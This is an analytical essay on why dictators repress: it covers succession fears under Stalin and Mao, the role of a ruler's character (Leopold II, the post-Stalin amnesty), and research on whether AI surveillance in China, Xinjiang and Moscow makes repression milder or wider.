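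The size of the benefit is less certain, because strong kings may have been better able to introduce primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law only if at least one successor took the throne under it and kept it for a year, so kings who tried to introduce primogeniture and failed don't count against it. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons, but this is weak evidence for Tullock because a usurper rarely lets his victim's son inherit.

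Saudi Arabia's recent history fits the argument about age. Zhou describes how King Salman, who took the throne in 2015, replaced a 71-year-old crown prince with a man in his fifties, then in 2017 replaced that man with his own son Mohammed, who was 31. Salman was about 80 and choosing between rivals for his throne, yet he executed neither of the men he removed.

Most modern autocrats can't rely on a royal family, but some have constitutional rules for succession. Frantz and Stein (2017) found in *Countering Coups* that dictators with succession rules faced fewer coup attempts, which they attribute to ambitious elites having more to gain by waiting. Meng (2021) found in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that African autocracies were more likely to have peaceful transitions if their constitutions named the vice-president as successor. Konrad and Mui (2017) argue in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*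 that an heir's position can also protect the ruler against other challengers.

Sharman suspects that these studies have cause and effect partly the wrong way round. Using 2,400 country-years from 103 countries, he estimated the risk of a coup in each year and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when the risk was high. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015), who studied 169 long-serving dictators, similarly argue that rulers appoint successors only when they can remove them, and that successors who behave aggressively are less likely to reach office. The rulers who most need a loyal heir seem least able to risk having one. The protective effect may still be real, because Frantz and Stein used a statistical method intended to deal with reverse causation.

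Naming an heir also shows the other contenders that they have lost. Sharman gives the example of Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, who in 2017, aged 93, cleared the way for his wife to succeed him. The army and his dismissed vice-president removed him within weeks.

This research shows that an unsettled succession can put a ruler in danger, which gives him a motive for repression. He might instead respond with bribes or by choosing a better heir, and none of the research measures cruelty directly.

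### How much do courtiers have to fear?

The minister in the example turned against a dying ruler because he had only a 40 per cent chance of surviving the succession. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) suggests that real ministers often have better prospects. They studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Their summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), reports that the regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. When autocrats left office in other ways, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent.

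Coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years in which a ruler died in office, compared with 32 per cent of the years in which one left by other means. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since the second group includes rulers removed by coups. The 87 per cent figure is still high, and even among highly personalist dictatorships, only 22 per cent collapsed when the ruler died.

If the minister's chance of keeping his post were 70 per cent, he would stay loyal even with two years of the reign left. Elites who understand this can let an old ruler die naturally. But individual members may not survive even if the regime does. Beria, for example, was executed after Stalin's death. The research also doesn't cover what an old ruler believes. Most autocrats avoid naming an heir, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022).

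### Stalin's last years

Stalin was about 70 in 1949 and had been seriously ill in 1945. Andrei Zhdanov, a possible successor, had died in 1948. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran economic planning, and Alexei Kuznetsov, a party secretary, had both been associates of Zhdanov and were now rising. Anastas Mikoyan, a veteran Politburo member, later recalled that Stalin had spoken of them as possible successors.

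Voznesensky and Kuznetsov were both victims of the purge known as the Leningrad affair. According to Russian Life (1999), the security minister, Viktor Abakumov, gave Stalin a list of 44 prisoners to try in secret. On the second day of the trial, in September 1950, Abakumov gave Stalin a list of six to execute. Stalin approved it, and executioners shot all six an hour after the court announced the sentence.

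Stalin's lieutenants also had a motive to destroy his possible heirs. Georgy Malenkov and Beria were competing with Zhdanov's group for influence, and both gained from its destruction. Historians have usually thought that Stalin started and directed the attack on Voznesensky, but files declassified more recently suggest that it grew out of rivalries in the inner circle. If so, the coming succession made Stalin's colleagues dangerous to one another, and Stalin had the losers executed.

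Stalin also turned on his oldest colleagues. He bugged their telephones and forced Vyacheslav Molotov to betray his wife, whom the police arrested in 1949. In October 1952 he attacked Molotov and Mikoyan before the Central Committee and left them out of the party's new inner bureau. The following January, Soviet newspapers accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Zhdanov and plotting to kill other leaders. The Doctors' Plot, as this became known, might have been the start of another large purge, but Stalin died in March and his successors soon freed the doctors.

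Nikita Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that Stalin "evidently had plans to finish off the old members of the Politburo", according to Time's *Khrushchev's Denunciation of Stalin*. He may have been right, but he was one of those members and had a strong motive to present them as Stalin's intended victims.

Gorlizki and Khlevniuk argue in *Cold Peace* (2006) that Stalin's behaviour in these years followed a clear political logic and was not simply paranoid. A weakening ruler has reason to humiliate the men who could replace him and to keep them too suspicious of one another to combine. But illness may also have contributed. The pathologists who examined Stalin's body found severe hardening of the arteries in his brain, which might have affected his judgement. The effects of illness are hard to separate from those of the succession, because his colleagues could also see from his illness that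 he might die soon.

Isolation is another possible cause, and it doesn't depend on age. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes losing power worse for the ruler, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for ability. He then makes worse decisions, which lead to more repression. By the early 1950s Stalin had been through this cycle many times, and few people around him would have told him that his doctors were innocent.

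Stalin did most of his killing in his late fifties, when he was healthy and his death seemed a long way off, which fits poorly with all these explanations. Police statistics show about 3,900 political death sentences from 1949 to early 1953, against hundreds of thousands in the Great Terror of 1937–38. Voznesensky was the only full member of the Politburo whom Stalin had shot after the war. But the camps and colonies held about 2.5 million people in the early 1950s, more than ever before, many of them under harsh laws against theft.

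### Mao and his heirs

Mao Zedong tried to prepare for his succession and came to regret it. He had seen how weak Malenkov was after Stalin's death, so he stepped back from daily government to let his colleagues build their own authority. Liu Shaoqi became head of state in 1959, and Mao told a foreign visitor in 1961 that Liu would succeed him. But Khrushchev had denounced Stalin only three years after he died, so Mao also knew that an heir could destroy his predecessor's reputation.

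In May 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, the party leadership warned in a notice that men like Khrushchev were "being trained as our successors". Mao demoted Liu that summer, and the party expelled him in 1968. Liu died in custody the next year after his captors denied him proper medical care.

This is one of the clearest cases of a ruler fearing his heir, but Mao's health doesn't explain the timing. He was 72 but fit enough to stage a swim in the Yangtze in July 1966, and his health didn't seriously decline until several years later. He also had reasons to remove Liu that were unrelated to age, since the two disagreed about policy, especially after the famine of 1959–61, which Liu had largely blamed on the leadership.

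The succession explains the wider violence less well. Mao took only a few weeks to demote Liu, but the sociologist Andrew Walder estimates that 1.1 to 1.6 million people died in the upheavals of 1966–71, most of them killed by authorities restoring order. Mao may have used the Red Guards to break up a party organisation that Liu's allies largely ran, much as van der Maat thinks the Rwandan hardliners used mobs to intimidate officials. But Mao had also killed on a large scale without a succession problem. By his own figure, the state executed about 700,000 people in the campaign against counter-revolutionaries in the early 1950s, when he was in his late fifties.

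Mao's next heir was Lin Biao, the defence minister, whom the party constitution named as successor in 1969. Lin was only 14 years younger than Mao, was in poor health and had the army's support, so by Tullock's reasoning he was a dangerous choice. He had also seen what happened to Liu. Mao began to attack Lin's allies in 1970, and in the summer of 1971 he toured the provinces, criticising Lin to local commanders. That September Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia while fleeing with his wife and son.

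The Chinese government said Lin had been plotting to kill Mao. Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun argue in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* (1996) that Lin was a sick and reluctant heir who mostly tried to follow Mao's wishes, and that his son was behind whatever plot there was. If they are right, Mao's suspicion helped create the danger, as in Zhou's account of mutual fear.

After 1971 Mao's health failed, and he saw fewer people and often governed through intermediaries, but he did not become more dangerous to his colleagues. He brought back Deng Xiaoping, whom he had purged in 1966, and when he turned on him again in 1976 he let Deng keep his party membership. He also left his last heir, Hua Guofeng, in place. This counts against the idea that illness and isolation make rulers more lethal, and it fits Zhou's prediction that a dying ruler stops removing his successors.

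### Age and years in office

Two examples can't show whether rulers generally become crueller as they age. There is little direct research on the question, but researchers have studied the effects of time in power. Melnick and colleagues found that freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in power, while Sudduth found that rulers who had come to power in a coup became less likely to purge after about six years. Both findings could be true if an established ruler restricts the public more but has fewer dangerous allies left.

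Long-serving rulers also seem to have less to fear from their colleagues. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher explains that personalist rulers sometimes fall to coups early on, but those who last 20 years are most likely to leave power by dying. This is partly because the rulers who were easy to overthrow are gone by then. A ruler who knew these odds would have less reason for a purge in his seventies than in his fifties.

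Age and tenure usually rise together, so a study would have to compare rulers of the same age who had held power for different lengths of time, and allow for their health and whether they had an heir. It would need young rulers as much as old ones, because an unsettled succession can be most dangerous just after the old ruler has died. Kim Jong-un inherited North Korea in his late twenties and had his uncle executed two years later, and Mehmed III had his brothers killed at the start of his reign.

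## How much depends on the ruler's own character?

The ideal way to separate a ruler's character from his position would be to put one person in two different offices, or several people in the same office. Nobody can run that experiment on dictators, but two historical cases resemble it. Leopold II of Belgium ruled two countries at once, and most Soviet institutions stayed in place after Stalin died in March 1953.

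### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State in central Africa. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled both countries at the same time under different institutions.

In Belgium, Leopold had to work with ministers and a parliament that answered to voters. Only 137,000 of its nearly six million people could vote at first, but Belgium was still unusually democratic for its time. Leopold twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, and he openly regretted that the constitution limited his power. Yet his reign brought reforms. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 he backed a large road and railway building programme to reduce unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned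 work for children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours a day.

In the Congo, Leopold II needed the support of only the men he paid to run it. He set quotas for rubber, which an armed force called the Force Publique enforced. Its men received low wages and depended on commissions for the wealth they delivered. They beat, maimed or killed people who missed their quotas. They also earned rewards for killing rebels and cut off right hands as proof, so they began taking hands from people who had not rebelled, including children. One soldier told a Danish missionary that an official had promised the men a shorter term of service if they brought in plenty of hands.

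Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have died so that Leopold and his associates could get rich. Nobody counted the Congo's population until the 1920s, so every estimate is partly a guess. The figure is better understood as a fall in population, which includes deaths from disease and hunger as well as children never born. Some historians think the fall was much smaller.

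Belgium and the Congo differed in more than their institutions. The Congolese were black, and many Europeans of the time thought Africans inferior. The Congolese also lived thousands of kilometres from Leopold, who never visited them, and their forced labour made him a fortune as world demand for rubber grew. Any of these differences could help explain why he treated them so much worse than he treated Belgians.

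To answer the objection about race, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who seized power in the independent Congo in 1965 and ruled it for 32 years. Mobutu was Congolese, but he too depended on a small group of supporters and stole on an enormous scale. By a rough estimate, he was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. So brutal rule in the Congo did not require a racist ruler. Racism may still have made a difference under Leopold, though, since far more people died during his rule.

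The Belgian state's takeover of the Congo in 1908 is a better test. The new rulers, like Leopold, were white, distant and interested in profit, yet Bueno de Mesquita judges their rule a significant improvement. Selectorate theory, which traces a ruler's behaviour to the number of supporters he needs, explains only part of this, because the Congolese had no vote in Belgium. They probably benefited because the atrocities had become an international scandal and Belgian politicians now had to answer for the colony.

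Leopold's two reigns show that institutions matter, but because the same man ruled both countries, comparing them can't rule out that character matters too. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's rule in the Congo better reflected his real character and that the constitution restrained him in Belgium. If so, a kinder owner might have run the Congo differently even with nobody to stop him. The case is also weak evidence about rulers who kill out of fear, since no Congolese general or crowd could have taken Leopold's throne in Brussels.

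### The Soviet Union without Stalin

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within about a week, as Tikhonov recounts in *The End of the Gulag*, Beria began issuing orders to close the main political cases, including the Doctors' Plot. On 26 March he proposed an amnesty, and over the next three months the state released about 1.5 million prisoners, 60 per cent of those in the camp system.

The table's prisoner numbers come from Zemskov's *Демография заключенных, спецпоселенцев и ссыльных* (1999), a study of Soviet prisoners and exiles. Its arrest figures come from Zhemkova's *The scale of Soviet political terror* and cover arrests by the security police, some of which were for ordinary crimes.

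| Year | Prisoners on 1 January | Security police arrests that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,881,570 | 638,509 |
| 1950 | 2,760,095 | 59,630 |
| 1952 | 2,662,402 | 17,747 |
| 1953 | 2,624,537 | 12,448 |
| 1954 | 1,474,085 | 1,495 |
| 1956 | 925,139 | 1,026 |
| 1958 | 840,603 | 2,325 |

There were about 3,900 political death sentences in Stalin's last years. The security police arrested 9,533 people from 1954 to 1958, which also gives a rough upper limit on executions in that period. Even if the state had shot everyone arrested, which it certainly didn't, the total would only have matched the number of executions in an average week of the Great Terror.

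The leaders also stopped killing one another after Beria, whom Tikhonov calls the last major political figure in Soviet history to be executed. After Molotov and Malenkov tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957, he sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and put Malenkov in charge of a power station.

The ruling party, its ideology and its foreign enemies hardly changed in the three weeks between Stalin's death and the amnesty. This is strong evidence that Stalin himself made a difference. The successors who granted the amnesty had all helped to carry out his policies, and one of them, Beria, had run his secret police.

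However, some of the decline had other causes. Security police arrests had already fallen under Stalin, from 74,273 in 1949 to 17,747 in 1952. The camps also cost more than they produced. In 1951 a deputy minister proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners out of them and into exile in remote regions, but his ministry rejected the plan. Tikhonov found that the amnesty covered almost the same categories of prisoner as this plan, and that about 61 per cent of those released had been convicted of theft. He thinks Stalin's death merely gave officials an excuse for a reform they had long wanted. Even so, a more generous version of the plan that failed under Stalin became law within weeks of his death.

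The ruler's position had changed too. Stalin had held the power of life and death over his colleagues, and none of them inherited it. They shared power at first, and each had good reason to stop the others from becoming a new Stalin. Their understanding that losers would not be killed protected them all. The new leaders still used force when they felt threatened. The Platform of European Memory and Conscience's *Soviet Gulag* describes the bloody suppression of mutinies in the camps after Stalin's death. Security police arrests more than tripled in 1957, the year after the Hungarian uprising.

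### When rulers die by chance

Most changes of leader are poor evidence of the effect leaders have. A recession might bring down a ruler, for example, and the economy might then recover no matter who replaced him. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. A heart attack comes at a more or less random moment, so anything unusual that follows is probably due to the change of leader.

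For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after. They then ranked the change against changes at other times in the same country. If leaders made no difference, these rankings would be spread evenly, but more than expected were near the top or the bottom.

The pattern was clear for autocrats, but Jones and Olken could not detect it for democratic leaders, of whom there were only 22. They estimated that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average, ahead of about five-sixths of autocrats, raises growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land and faced an insurgency. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, it grew by 2.4 per cent a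 year under a successor who moved towards free markets and peace.

But growth is a poor measure of cruelty, since a brutal ruler can preside over a boom. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in civil or foreign wars after leaders died, though wars are rare enough that the study could have missed an effect. Applying their method to political killings would test more directly how much a ruler's character affects cruelty.

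A new ruler also differs from the old one in more than character. He may be younger, have no executions to answer for and not yet control the police. Some of the apparent effect of a ruler's character could therefore come from his position. *Leader Value Added* also points out that Jones and Olken's result shows that leaders matter in general but provides little information about any particular leader.

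### Does one-man rule make repression worse?

When a dictator concentrates power in his own hands, repression tends to increase. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) found this in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, using new data on how far each dictator had personalized power. Bagwell, Rains and LaVelle (2024) found in *Of One's Own Making* that human rights can suffer under leaders who justify their rule by their personal qualities.

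These findings could support an explanation based on either incentives or character. A ruler with sole control depends on fewer people, which gives him a stronger incentive to repress everyone else. But he also has fewer colleagues who can restrain him, so his character has more effect.

Repression increases on average under one-man rule. If such rule only gave the ruler's character more freedom, we might expect it to make some dictatorships harsher and others milder, with little change in the average. Jones and Olken found something like this for economic growth, which rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others. The average increase in repression suggests that sole rulers face similar incentives, or that the men who take sole power tend to be ruthless already.

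Danger to the ruler could also increase both personal power and repression. Timoneda and Chin show that dictators make large, rapid gains in personal power after failed coups. Failed coups also give dictators reason to arrest more people, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other.

### The case for character

Some tyrants seem to go further than their own interests require. In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, Glad (2002) uses Stalin, Hitler, Saddam Hussein and several ancient rulers to examine why tyrants undermine themselves once they have power. She thinks the best explanation is a narcissistic personality with a severely deficient conscience. Such a man has some advantages in the struggle for power, and his aggression can be an effective response to real dangers. Once he has consolidated power, however, he loses touch with reality and acts on fantasies he previously had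 to hold in check. His plans go wrong and he becomes more paranoid.

This would help explain why Stalin killed so many people after he had defeated his rivals. But Egorov and Sonin's cycle of repression and bad decisions could lead even a ruler without an abnormal personality to make disastrous decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out this model, and its examples include decisions by two of the rulers Glad studied, Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam's invasion of Kuwait.

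Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue more broadly that a ruler's character matters. They call people malevolent if they score very highly on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without regard for morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic, which counts against the idea that high office creates them in people who didn't already have them.

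Althaus and Baumann think Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had such traits. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and ordered their loved ones to watch. After the attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944, he had plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, later said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over.

People who think the ruler's character matters point to rulers who behaved better in autocratic systems. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. Juan Carlos I inherited a dictatorship in Spain and helped turn it into a democracy.

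Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may be quicker to notice signs of malevolence in leaders who caused disasters. If so, some of the apparent link between character and mass killing comes from hindsight. They also think extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than leaders' personalities have.

### Why history can't tell us the share of each

The two explanations fit together. Althaus and Baumann point out that without the rule of law, people who are reluctant to murder or betray others are at a disadvantage. An insecure system therefore tends to promote ruthless people. It then rewards them for ruthlessness in office. Years of real plots and frightened informants may also make them more suspicious.

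Suppose one in ten ambitious politicians is ruthless, and a ruthless one is twice as likely as the others to survive each violent struggle for power. After four struggles, 64 per cent of the survivors will be ruthless. In a country where ruthlessness brings no advantage, the share stays at 10 per cent.

Suppose also that in a dangerous office, a ruthless ruler kills 1,000 people and a milder one kills 400. In a safe office, they kill 300 and 100. With these numbers, rulers in the dangerous office kill 784 people on average and those in the safe office kill 120.

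Rulers in the dangerous office would kill 460 people on average if only 10 per cent of them were ruthless. So the office accounts for 340 of the 664 extra deaths, and the kind of person who reaches it accounts for the other 324. But a historian would see only the two averages, which would be unchanged if character had no effect and every ruler killed 784 people in the dangerous office and 120 in the safe one.

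How much of the cruelty is due to character depends on the office in which we measure it, so even a historian who knew all the numbers could not give a single correct answer. Raising the share of ruthless rulers from 10 to 64 per cent adds 324 deaths in the dangerous office but only 108 in the safe one.

Hereditary rulers partly avoid the problem because most did not have to win a violent struggle. Researchers could compare heirs to secure thrones with heirs to contested ones. But a father who chooses among his sons may still prefer the toughest, and growing up in a palace full of plots could shape a prince's character before he takes power.

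### Cruelty that brings no gain

Individual acts can be more informative than averages. A cruel act that makes a ruler safer or richer fits both a structural explanation and one based on character, because a frightened or greedy man might order it and so might a sadist. Cruelty that brings him nothing, or puts him in greater danger, counts against a purely structural explanation. We have to judge the act by what he believed at the time, since a badly informed ruler can order useless or dangerous cruelty by mistake, without any taste for it.

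Severing hands in the Congo served a purpose, though it looks like pure sadism. Officers who had not seen the fighting wanted proof of the killings they rewarded, and terror helped to extract rubber. The system served these aims badly, because soldiers could earn rewards by mutilating anyone, and a maimed villager could gather less rubber. But Leopold grew very rich from the violence as a whole, so the severed hands fit the structural explanation fairly well.

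Hitler's film of the executions is harder to explain by his position. Almost any dictator would have punished men who had tried to kill him, and showing the film to army officers might have frightened them, but watching it again and again himself did not make him safer. If Speer was telling the truth, this is good evidence of sadism, though after the war Speer had every reason to make Hitler look monstrous and himself look different. The men would almost certainly have died even if Hitler had not been a sadist, and his pleasure in watching them does not by itself explain why he had millions of other people killed.

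## Does AI surveillance make repression milder or wider?

New technology can change what a ruler knows and how easily he can act, though it is unlikely to change his character. Better information could make repression milder, since more accurate police can remove the same threat with fewer innocent victims, as in the imaginary town. However, cameras and databases also make opponents easier to find and arrest, so a ruler might arrest more of them.

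Whether AI surveillance makes repression milder or wider probably depends on how the ruler governed before. Stalin's police shot people by category because they couldn't tell which individuals were opponents, so better information could have let them shoot fewer. Most modern dictators don't rule that way. A ruler who can't identify his opponents may leave most of them alone and try to keep the public content. For him, better information makes it cheaper to repress opponents than to keep the public content.

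### Arrests instead of welfare

Xu's argument in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) applies to stable dictatorships that can't live off oil or similar income. A large protest there needs both the few radical opponents and the many moderate ones. A ruler who can't tell them apart spends on things like pensions and health care, which keep the moderates at home.

Suppose a protest would cost the ruler 300, and a welfare programme costing 100 would prevent it. A round of arrests costs 40, but prevents the protest only if the police find the radicals. If they have a 50 per cent chance of finding them, relying on arrests costs him 190 on average, including the risk of a protest, so he pays for welfare. If surveillance raises the chance to 90 per cent, the average falls to 70, so he drops the welfare programme. His police make fewer mistakes, but more people are in prison and everyone else has lost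 their benefits.

Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that some places completed before others. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop him. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005. Over the next two years, security spending by their county governments rose by roughly 4 to 12 per cent more than elsewhere, depending on the estimation method. These figures exclude the cost of the system itself, which the central government mostly paid for.

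The second phase put street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Compared with other counties, the cameras added about 0.1 recorded political detentions a year per county, nearly doubling the low average of 0.13. Most of the detentions in the data were for offences such as speech and association.

Counties with the first-phase system also raised welfare and farm spending less than other counties did. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so that extra spending alone doesn't explain it.

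Some of the results are open to other explanations. Grain output in the camera counties was about 5 per cent lower than the comparison predicted, which Xu treats as a sign of reduced investment in farming. But these counties may have been urbanising faster, in which case they may have differed from the others in other ways too. The gap in political detentions had closed by 2017, and Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance.

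### Repression before protest

Technology also helps a ruler's opponents, who can organise a rally by phone even if the police can tap their calls. Dragu and Lupu (2020) model both effects in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*. The government chooses how hard to try to stop an opposition group from organising, and at the same time the group chooses how hard to try to bring the government down. Better technology makes both efforts easier.

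In the simplest version, the government's effort, *r*, equals its chance of stopping the group early. The group's effort, *p*, equals its chance of success if the government fails to stop it. Holding power is worth 1, and effort reduces the government's payoff by *r*²/2*t* and the group's by *p*²/2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology. The government does best by choosing *r* = *tp*, and the group by choosing *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving the two equations gives *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²).

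| Technology (*t*) | Government stops the group early | Group succeeds if not stopped | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

Better technology puts the government in more danger when the technology is still basic, but once it is advanced, opponents make less effort because they expect the government to stop them. Preventive repression rises with technology in both cases. It would rise even if technology helped only the opposition, because the government would respond to the greater danger.

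Violence could fall at the same time. Dragu and Lupu point out that the worst abuses, such as mass killings, tend to happen after people have mobilised, while prevention relies more on surveillance and censorship. A government that prevents every protest has none to put down violently, so a fall in killings could mean that repression is working. Repression could therefore become both milder and wider.

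In the model, however, the government directs all its effort at its real opponents, so we can't use the model to judge whether better technology would spare people the police now arrest by mistake.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In the 2010s, Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared government contracts with reports of protests, demands and threats in each prefecture. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, local security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

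Police bought AI where they expected trouble, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead, because some conditions make unrest more likely when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had also bought more cameras, the weather's effect was about half as large, although cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local government.

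This is fairly good evidence that the technology helped suppress unrest, though the estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depended mainly on AI. They measured unrest rather than arrests, so their results don't show whether the police locked up likely protesters or people became too afraid to join in.

Fear probably played some part. Later research by Xu, described in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022), found that digital surveillance discourages political participation and can spread without much resistance because it is unintrusive. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that surveillance in China also makes people more compliant in everyday life, but this effect weakens as they get used to being watched.

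Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. That could make repression cheaper, but it is unclear whether China's total spending on it has fallen. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. Total spending can rise if the police watch more people, even if watching each person costs less.

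### Screening a region and searching for protesters

In Xinjiang, the authorities gathered huge amounts of information about individuals and still detained people en masse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes the region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system meant to identify security threats. It combines data on biometrics, medical history, utility use, locations, digital communications and even second-hand cars. Some of the cameras connected to it use algorithms designed to recognise Uyghurs.

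The platform's warning signs were often arbitrary. Officials could report people for donating to a mosque or preaching without permission. Other signs included emotions and changes in facial expressions or skin pores. The police used advanced computer vision to collect some of this information, but investigators found that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined whom the police detained.

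If a government banned donations to mosques, surveillance could identify donors with near-perfect accuracy and still reveal almost nothing about who was planning violence. Stalin's police used nationality as a sign of disloyalty, and it was similarly unreliable. More data doesn't protect innocent people if the ruler treats ordinary religious life as a threat.

The platform may not have caused the mass detentions, since leaders could have decided on them first and then used the platform to choose whom to detain. Sania and colleagues conclude that the harm such systems do depends on how people design and use them, and doesn't require highly capable AI. They also found some of the same dangerous features in systems that democracies use.

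Moscow's police have used surveillance for repression on a much smaller scale than police in Xinjiang. The city introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the metro, as a modern way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them preventively, shortly before major holidays when no protest was planned.

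Moscow's police were mostly looking for people they already knew of, while the Xinjiang platform screened a whole population. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI is much better at recognising a known suspect than at picking out dangerous strangers. If they are right, surveillance is most likely to reduce wrongful arrests where the police already have a particular suspect.

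### Can a censor learn from frightened people?

Yang points out in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that frightened people hide their views from a ruler's computers as well as from the ruler. AI learns to censor from what people have written. Under heavy repression, critics keep quiet or use coded language, so the AI has few clear examples of dissent to learn from and becomes worse at recognising it. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, calls it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

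Yang tested the idea in an experiment with Chinese censorship data. AI became less accurate as repression increased, and even less accurate during political crises, when people say what they really think. More data did not easily solve the problem.

Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, says Chinese platforms still need human censors to make the final decision on ambiguous posts. In 2022, protesters against covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. China still depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*.

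But censors can respond quickly once they know what to look for. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese social media users began discussing it, and the authorities soon suppressed the topic. One WeChat user reported that a joke about Xi and immortality he had sent to a colleague never arrived. Blocking a phrase for everyone is crude, but it works without having to distinguish dissent from a harmless joke.

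Yang also found that data from freer countries can make AI better at censorship. Law thinks the benefit is limited, because the coded language on Chinese platforms has little in common with posts on Western ones. Large language models may weaken this objection, because they are trained on text from many countries and can often interpret a pun from its context. They have also improved greatly since Yang's early results in 2023. But even a model that could decode every post would provide little information about people who had stopped posting.

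### False alarms and missed threats

Any system that scores people as risks needs a cut-off above which the police act. Suppose ten people in a population of a million are real threats. A low cut-off might flag nine of them along with 10,000 harmless people. A higher one might flag only 500 harmless people, but only four of the threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Too many false alarms overwhelm the police and anger the public, but reducing them leaves more dangerous opponents free.

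Some rulers already have such a cut-off to adjust. Law describes leaked documents about surveillance systems, exported by China, that flag internet users or traffic as suspicious. Human analysts review the alerts and can adjust the system's sensitivity.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think rulers tend to swing between the two errors, tightening control until it provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosening it. Their main example is China's covid health codes. A red code could confine someone to their home, and some people received one by mistake with no workable way to appeal. After protests in November 2022, the government dropped many of its covid restrictions, although it also detained some of the protesters. False alarms were only part of the reason, because the economic cost of the restrictions had also been growing.

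Officials in Henan province also reportedly abused the health codes in 2022, turning bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. A more accurate system would not have protected the depositors, because the officials had correctly identified the people they wanted to stop.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort data to please their superiors. Some trade-off will probably remain, but it could become much less severe. A system that wrongly flagged one harmless person in 10,000 would produce only about 100 false alarms per million people, few enough for the police to investigate each one. Anastasopoulos and Lian also say human checks create a bottleneck, but language models could do much of the checking by reading a suspect's messages.

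Checks protect innocent people only if those in charge want them to. Israel's army says its analysts verified the military targets that its Lavender system suggested in Gaza. But investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent only 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. A ruler who cared little about mistakes could likewise use a more accurate system to catch more opponents rather than spare more innocent people.

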